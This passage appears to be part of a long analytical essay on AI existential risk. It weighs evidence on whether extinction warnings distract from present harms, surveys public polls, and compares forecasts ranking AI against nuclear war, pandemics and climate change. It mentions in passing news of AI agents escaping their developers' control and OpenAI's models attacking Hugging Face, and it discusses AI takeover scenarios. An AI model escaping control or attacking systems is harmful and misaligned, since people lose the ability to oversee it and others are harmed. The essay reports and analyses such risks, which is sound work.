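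Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

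The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
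| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would seem to succeed by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction argument. It is about 5% of the scale and just short of statistical significance after the correction. It did not recur in the larger third study, where the estimate was +0.11, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 (calculated from the published p-value). A fall as large as the earlier one is therefore unlikely. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

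These experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people less worried about present harms soon afterwards. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

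Participants saw the headlines once, whereas the warnings of September 2026 went on for weeks. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, but an editor with one front page or a committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly finds that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

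### American fears in the autumn of 2026

Polls after the September warnings also give little sign that the public forgot present harms. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. If fear of extinction had replaced everyday worries, the second figure might have fallen. However, two polls can't isolate the effect of the warnings, because the campaigns against data centres could have raised that share at the same time.

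Quinnipiac also asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Even after weeks of stories about agents that had escaped their developers' control, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents.

About eight in ten adults thought the government should make it a priority to protect workers and to keep AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought development was too fast. Only about half considered it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said this about competing with China. These figures suggest that Americans do not trade protecting jobs against keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm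 humans?* found that most people worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Gallup (2026) found that concern about losing jobs to AI had risen.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals would therefore be a good group in which to test whether fear of extinction draws attention from present harms, but these figures don't show whether their concern about bias or surveillance fell.

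### Summits, laws and grants

The claim about policymakers has better support. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers replied that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

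After the American elections of November 2026, Bender and Hanna complained on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that voters had just rejected data centres and leading Democrats had responded by moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" groups (*Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, 2026). The three major AI proposals in Congress are consistent with this complaint, because they concern the most advanced models and would not have stopped a simple formula like Robodebt's.

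By contrast, eight states sued OpenAI five weeks after Coxon resigned, mainly over what it had told parents about safety, and voters approved nearly every local measure to restrict data centres. If the September warnings were meant to distract these states and voters, they failed. Present harms might still have received more attention without the warnings, but nobody can observe that directly.

A 2023 analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cite tried to estimate from Google searches whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright fell by the same amount. For most other present harms and the people who campaign on them, the effect was too small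 to distinguish from zero.

The analysis controlled for general interest in AI but assumed that no unmeasured influence affected both kinds of search, which its author admitted was unrealistic. A single news story about a lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, could make people search for both extinction and copyright. The author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics.

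The same analysis also covers grants. In August 2023, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's research institute $1.1 million over two years. Its 2021 grant was $1 million over three years, so yearly support rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. The Algorithmic Justice League also received more than before. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so these figures are evidence only against an immediate collapse in funding. They also don't show how much money went to existential risk instead.

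The search and grant data mostly cover well-known American and British organisations, and the experiments used only American and British participants. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the distraction argument to poorer countries. It argues that when rich countries treat extinction as the most important risk, they encourage investment in the digital economy and overlook people who are already suffering, and it mentions misinformation in Kenya. Kenyans harmed in this way can't vote in the countries where most large AI companies are based, so American polls can't show whether this version of the argument is right.

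### Jobs and children move people more

Some people who worry about extinction have concluded that they should talk about it less. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) regard extinction as a real possibility and want the public to demand regulation. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tried to find out which messages would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative.

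In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

Among the message themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. But although people in focus groups cared about jobs, they rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

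The result counts against the distraction argument, since the least compelling theme is unlikely to draw attention from the others. The paper's search data also count against it. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after ChatGPT's release, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

Each theme had only three messages, though, so the wording of one could greatly affect the theme's result. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the mental health theme. The test also took place almost a year before Coxon resigned. The response to his posts suggests that a warning of extinction can attract a great deal of attention when it comes from someone who has just left an AI company.

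Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using everyday concerns to create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks in general. Campaigners who did this would draw attention to present harms. But they could also use parents' fear of chatbots to win support for laws on superintelligence that would do little for children. Critics of existential talk would then have a different complaint, that campaigners were using present harms without fixing them.

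### Who gains from the warnings

Critics accused those who warn of extinction of self-interest before the events of September, but the accusation became much louder afterwards. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who give such warnings are claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. In May, Bender had accused the companies of saying "look over here" while the environmental damage and exploitation of workers continued, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026), Bender, Hanna and Muldowney also say that the industry's optimists and pessimists both believe powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable, and that this belief helps the industry.

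Warnings of extinction would be an unusual sales pitch. Tobacco companies, by contrast, denied for decades that their products killed people. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings, although a few days of trading prove little. The warnings have not made the public trust the industry either. In a Quinnipiac University poll, only 24% of Americans had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. The warnings could still be meant mainly for investors and officials. An official who believes that AI may soon decide the fate of humanity has a reason to listen to the few companies that build it, and possibly to write rules that suit them.

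If a speaker stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to check the claim and to treat the speaker's word as weaker evidence, but it can't show that the claim is false. As an invented example, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. A company that profits from alarm would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The company's warning should still raise the listener's estimate, but only to about 13%. If someone with nothing to gain would give the same warning 80% of the time if the danger were real but only 10% of the time if it were not, that person's warning should raise the estimate to about 47%.

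Like Andreessen and Uuk, most people in this debate have something to gain. Bender and Hanna's reading list for people anxious about AI begins with their own book. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Their jobs depend on the industry, but slower development could cost them money.

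Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word is therefore especially valuable. Hugging Face called the police before it knew that the attack came from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI did not invent the incident as marketing. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% has no comparable support. Ball complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger reached it. Reporters should have asked, and Hubinger would owe them an answer even if he had no connection with Anthropic.

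## Is AI the greatest threat?

If Hubinger is right that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, it is a far greater threat than any other known danger. But people mean different things by "the greatest threat". Some mean the disaster most likely to happen, and others mean the one that would do the most harm. A threat can also rank first because its damage would be permanent, or because hardly anyone is working to prevent it.

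Climate change is the most certain of the large dangers, since it has already begun, and another pandemic will surely come. Neither is likely to kill everyone. Nuclear war could kill billions of people within a few years, but survivors could start rebuilding, whereas a hostile AI might try to stop them. AI's rank therefore depends on whether the dangers are compared by certainty, number of deaths or chance of recovery.

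### Ord's ranking

The best-known ranking is in Ord's *The Precipice*. He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, in the broad sense that includes permanent dystopia. He gave 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His total for all causes was about 1 in 6.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord warning readers not to treat his numbers as objective or precise, and saying he meant them to show the right order of magnitude. His AI estimate also concerns unaligned systems, so it doesn't clearly cover a coup by people whose AI obeys them.

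In February 2024 Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, declined to give new numbers, because none had moved far enough to matter at that level of precision. But he did say which way they had moved:

- **Climate change: down.** Emissions were heading well below the worst scenario. Scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme heating less likely.
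- **Nuclear war: up.** Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the money for work on reducing nuclear risk, had pulled out.
- **Pandemics: mixed.** Vaccine makers had worked far faster than anyone expected, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next outbreak.
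- **AI: mixed.** Language models had learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and they were not inherently agents. Against that, the largest companies in the world had begun to race each other.

In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said that reinforcement learning had made AI models more like agents again, which he found sad. He thought AI posed the greatest risk at the moment, especially this decade, but wouldn't guess what the greatest risk would be in seventy years.

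### Nuclear war or AI?

The most detailed comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit. Between June and October 2022, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on particular risks, made forecasts, argued over them in teams and revised them. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table compares the superforecasters' median forecasts, as reported by Hadshar, with Ord's estimates.

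| Danger | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Climate change | – | – | 0.1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely to kill everyone. One reason for the low estimate of nuclear extinction, according to Ord, is that nobody has found a scientific mechanism by which a war with today's arsenals would cause it. Some forecasters also doubted that AI would kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. The tournament's AI experts were much more worried, giving a 12% chance that AI would kill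 a tenth of humanity and a 3% chance that it would kill everyone.

Even within one group's forecasts, the ranking can depend on how many people a catastrophe short of extinction is assumed to kill. If it kills a tenth of today's eight billion people, the superforecasters' figures imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear weapons. If it kills a fifth, they imply about 58 million from AI and 69 million from nuclear weapons.

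AI ranked higher on neglect than its probability would suggest. When the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing these risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, superforecasters ended the tournament giving the largest share to nuclear weapons. They apparently thought that AI was underfunded, though not that it deserved the most money overall. Those answers are from 2022, before ChatGPT. Since then, governments have begun to address AI risk and work on nuclear risk has lost its main donor, so the gap in neglect may have narrowed.

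### Three thousand researchers and some smaller groups

The largest survey is by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who received responses from 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question's wording.

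Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that such questions promote the idea they are supposed to measure. The *FAQ* from the survey team, AI Impacts, replies that four differently worded questions got similar answers. That is true, but researchers whose question named a particular cause, people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. Those asked about AI in general gave 5%, although the general case includes the particular one. Different people answered the two questions, but the samples were large, so the wording probably caused the difference.

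Only 15% of the researchers who received the survey took part, though Grace and colleagues found no sign that this distorted the results much. Only about one respondent in ten had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so most were neither campaigners nor people who had studied the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer survey, from May and June 2026, which asked experts for forecasts under different rates of AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if by then it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. In the fast case, the experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, which clearly makes it the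 greatest catastrophic threat in their view. In the slow case they attributed about 30% to AI, so it may not be the greatest.

A group that works on these risks full-time gave much higher estimates. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people invited to a conference on existential security was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think the risk is small rarely choose to work on it full-time, so this result is hard to generalise.

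| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, with slow progress | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, with fast progress | 10% |
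| Conference attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

These figures measure different outcomes, though people often compare them as if they were estimates of the same thing. Someone could consistently accept both the superforecasters' figure for extinction and the attendees' 25%, provided that nearly all of the 25% was for disempowerment rather than extinction.

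### What a small probability is worth

Three estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 show why these differences matter. The AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The lowest estimate, 0.088%, comes from the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting what other participants would say. Suppose a $100 billion safety programme would remove one hundredth of the risk, however large the risk is.

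| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths, of 8 billion | Expected lives saved by the programme | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.088% | 7 million | 70,000 | $1.4 million |
| 0.38% | 30 million | 304,000 | $330,000 |
| 3% | 240 million | 2.4 million | $42,000 |

American regulators routinely accept costs of more than $10 million to prevent one death. By that standard the programme is a bargain even for the most sceptical of the three groups, without any assumption about future generations. But the best malaria charities save a life for around $5,000. To save lives as cheaply, the programme would have to remove about 8% of the risk if the experts are right, and about two-thirds if the superforecasters are.

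The assumption that $100 billion would remove one hundredth of the risk is invented, and it matters as much as the probability does. Nobody knows the real fraction. It could be zero, and a badly designed programme could make things worse, for instance by putting all advanced AI in the hands of one government.

### Numbers without a track record

Forecasters normally earn trust by being right many times, which is impossible here. Even humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Someone who now finds 0.38% and 3% equally credible should then raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only 50.7%.

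The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 shorter-range questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. When asked to assume that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070, the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. Their 2022 estimates were therefore low partly because they expected slower AI progress than has occurred, but they weren't necessarily wrong about what powerful AI would do.

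Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will arrive in time to prove them wrong. In a separate test on members of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the organisers changed how they asked the question and gave examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible, but the example makes it hard to treat any one median as a measurement.

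Calculations that break the risk into steps, like Carlsmith's, also magnify small errors. If a catastrophe requires ten things to go wrong and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the overall chance is 11%. With 90% at each step it is 35%, and with 70% it is 3%. Someone whose estimate for every step is a little too low or too high will therefore be off by a factor of three or more. Listing steps can also hide other ways to reach the same outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki, who decline to estimate a probability, point out that blocking one essential step lowers the risk from that pathway but leaves the alternatives to be examined.

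### Thorstad's corrections

Counting people who don't exist yet leads to much larger claims. Bostrom calculated that humanity's future on Earth could contain 10<sup>16</sup> lives, based on a billion people at a time for a billion years. He concluded, in a passage that Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. By this reasoning, almost any project with some hope of preventing extinction would be worth more than curing malaria, which many people take as a sign that the method is flawed.

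David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford, accepts the method for the sake of argument but disputes the inputs. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) argues that such estimates confuse two kinds of risk, leave out later dangers and assume a large future population.

The mistake is to confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over all of history. A billion years is ten million centuries. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an average risk of about 2 in a million per century. People alive today can reduce the risk in this century, but lowering the cumulative risk depends on reducing the risk in nearly every other century too.

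Later dangers also reduce the value of preventing extinction now. If the risk stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 every century, humanity could expect to last only five more centuries after surviving this one. Preventing extinction now would therefore save about five centuries of human life on average, which is a great deal but far less than ten million. At a constant risk of 1 in 1,000, it would save about a thousand centuries. Oddly, the more dangerous someone thinks the world will always be, the less they should value escaping any one danger.

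Ord replies that the danger need not stay high. He hopes humanity will reach "existential security", a state in which it has reduced the risk and built institutions that keep it low. If that is likely, surviving this century may be worth nearly as much as Bostrom thought. But then the argument for putting existential risk above everything else depends on a hopeful forecast about institutions thousands of years from now, and there is even less evidence for that forecast than for the ones about AI.

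Another reason for doubt is that birth rates have fallen below replacement in much of the world, so the future may hold far fewer people than the planet could feed. These doubts don't affect the $100 billion example, which counts only people alive today. Thorstad's criticism is a strong objection to the claim that existential risk outweighs everything, but it does little to weaken the case for spending serious money on that risk.

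### Prosperous and powerless

Most of these calculations count deaths, so they can't be used to rank the loss of freedom. Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential risk into catastrophes that end in a permanent loss and permanent losses that happen without any catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, from which humanity would recover nine times out of ten, and a 4% chance that people lose power for good while staying healthy and rich. The existential risk is then 5%, which is the 1% chance of a catastrophe without recovery plus the 4%. A survey about mass deaths would measure the 10%, nearly all of it recoverable, and miss the 4%.

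Whether to include that 4% in the total is a value judgement, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. The people surveyed in February 2026 disagreed about it. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought such a future might not be bad. If disempowerment is five times as likely as extinction, it is the larger expected loss for anyone who considers it more than a fifth as bad.

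Someone who cares only about how happy people are will put it far below a fifth. A comfortable world without self-rule could contain billions of good lives for a very long time, whereas extinction would leave none. The more weight a person gives to future generations, the wider this gap becomes. Someone who thinks self-rule is part of living well will see a loss in every one of those lives, but may still prefer them to extinction. Very few people would prefer human extinction to a future in which humanity lived well under a ruler it couldn't remove.

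People do trade political influence for money. Almost nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who can't vote there, and most moved for the wages. But their stay is usually temporary, they remain citizens of another country, and they haven't given up the political rights of all their descendants.

Freedom also matters to people who care only about comfort. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because rulers who face elections and newspapers have good reasons to prevent one. A powerless humanity would have no such protection if its ruler became careless or cruel. A fair comparison between extinction and a "prosperous but powerless" future therefore has to include the chance that the prosperity ends.

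Losses of freedom that might be reversible are much more likely than any of these permanent outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert thought that if AI progressed quickly, there would be a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Today there are two, China and Russia. This would be an existential catastrophe only if it became permanent, but it would leave fewer free countries to resist one.

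People using AI to seize power may also be the more neglected danger. Of the 59 people surveyed in February, 43 wanted their field to put more effort into preventing this, while on average respondents leaned slightly towards putting less into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. The organisers had circulated essays recommending that shift, and some attendees read them before answering, so the result partly reflects the essays. It is still notable because the respondents had spent years worrying about machines taking over.
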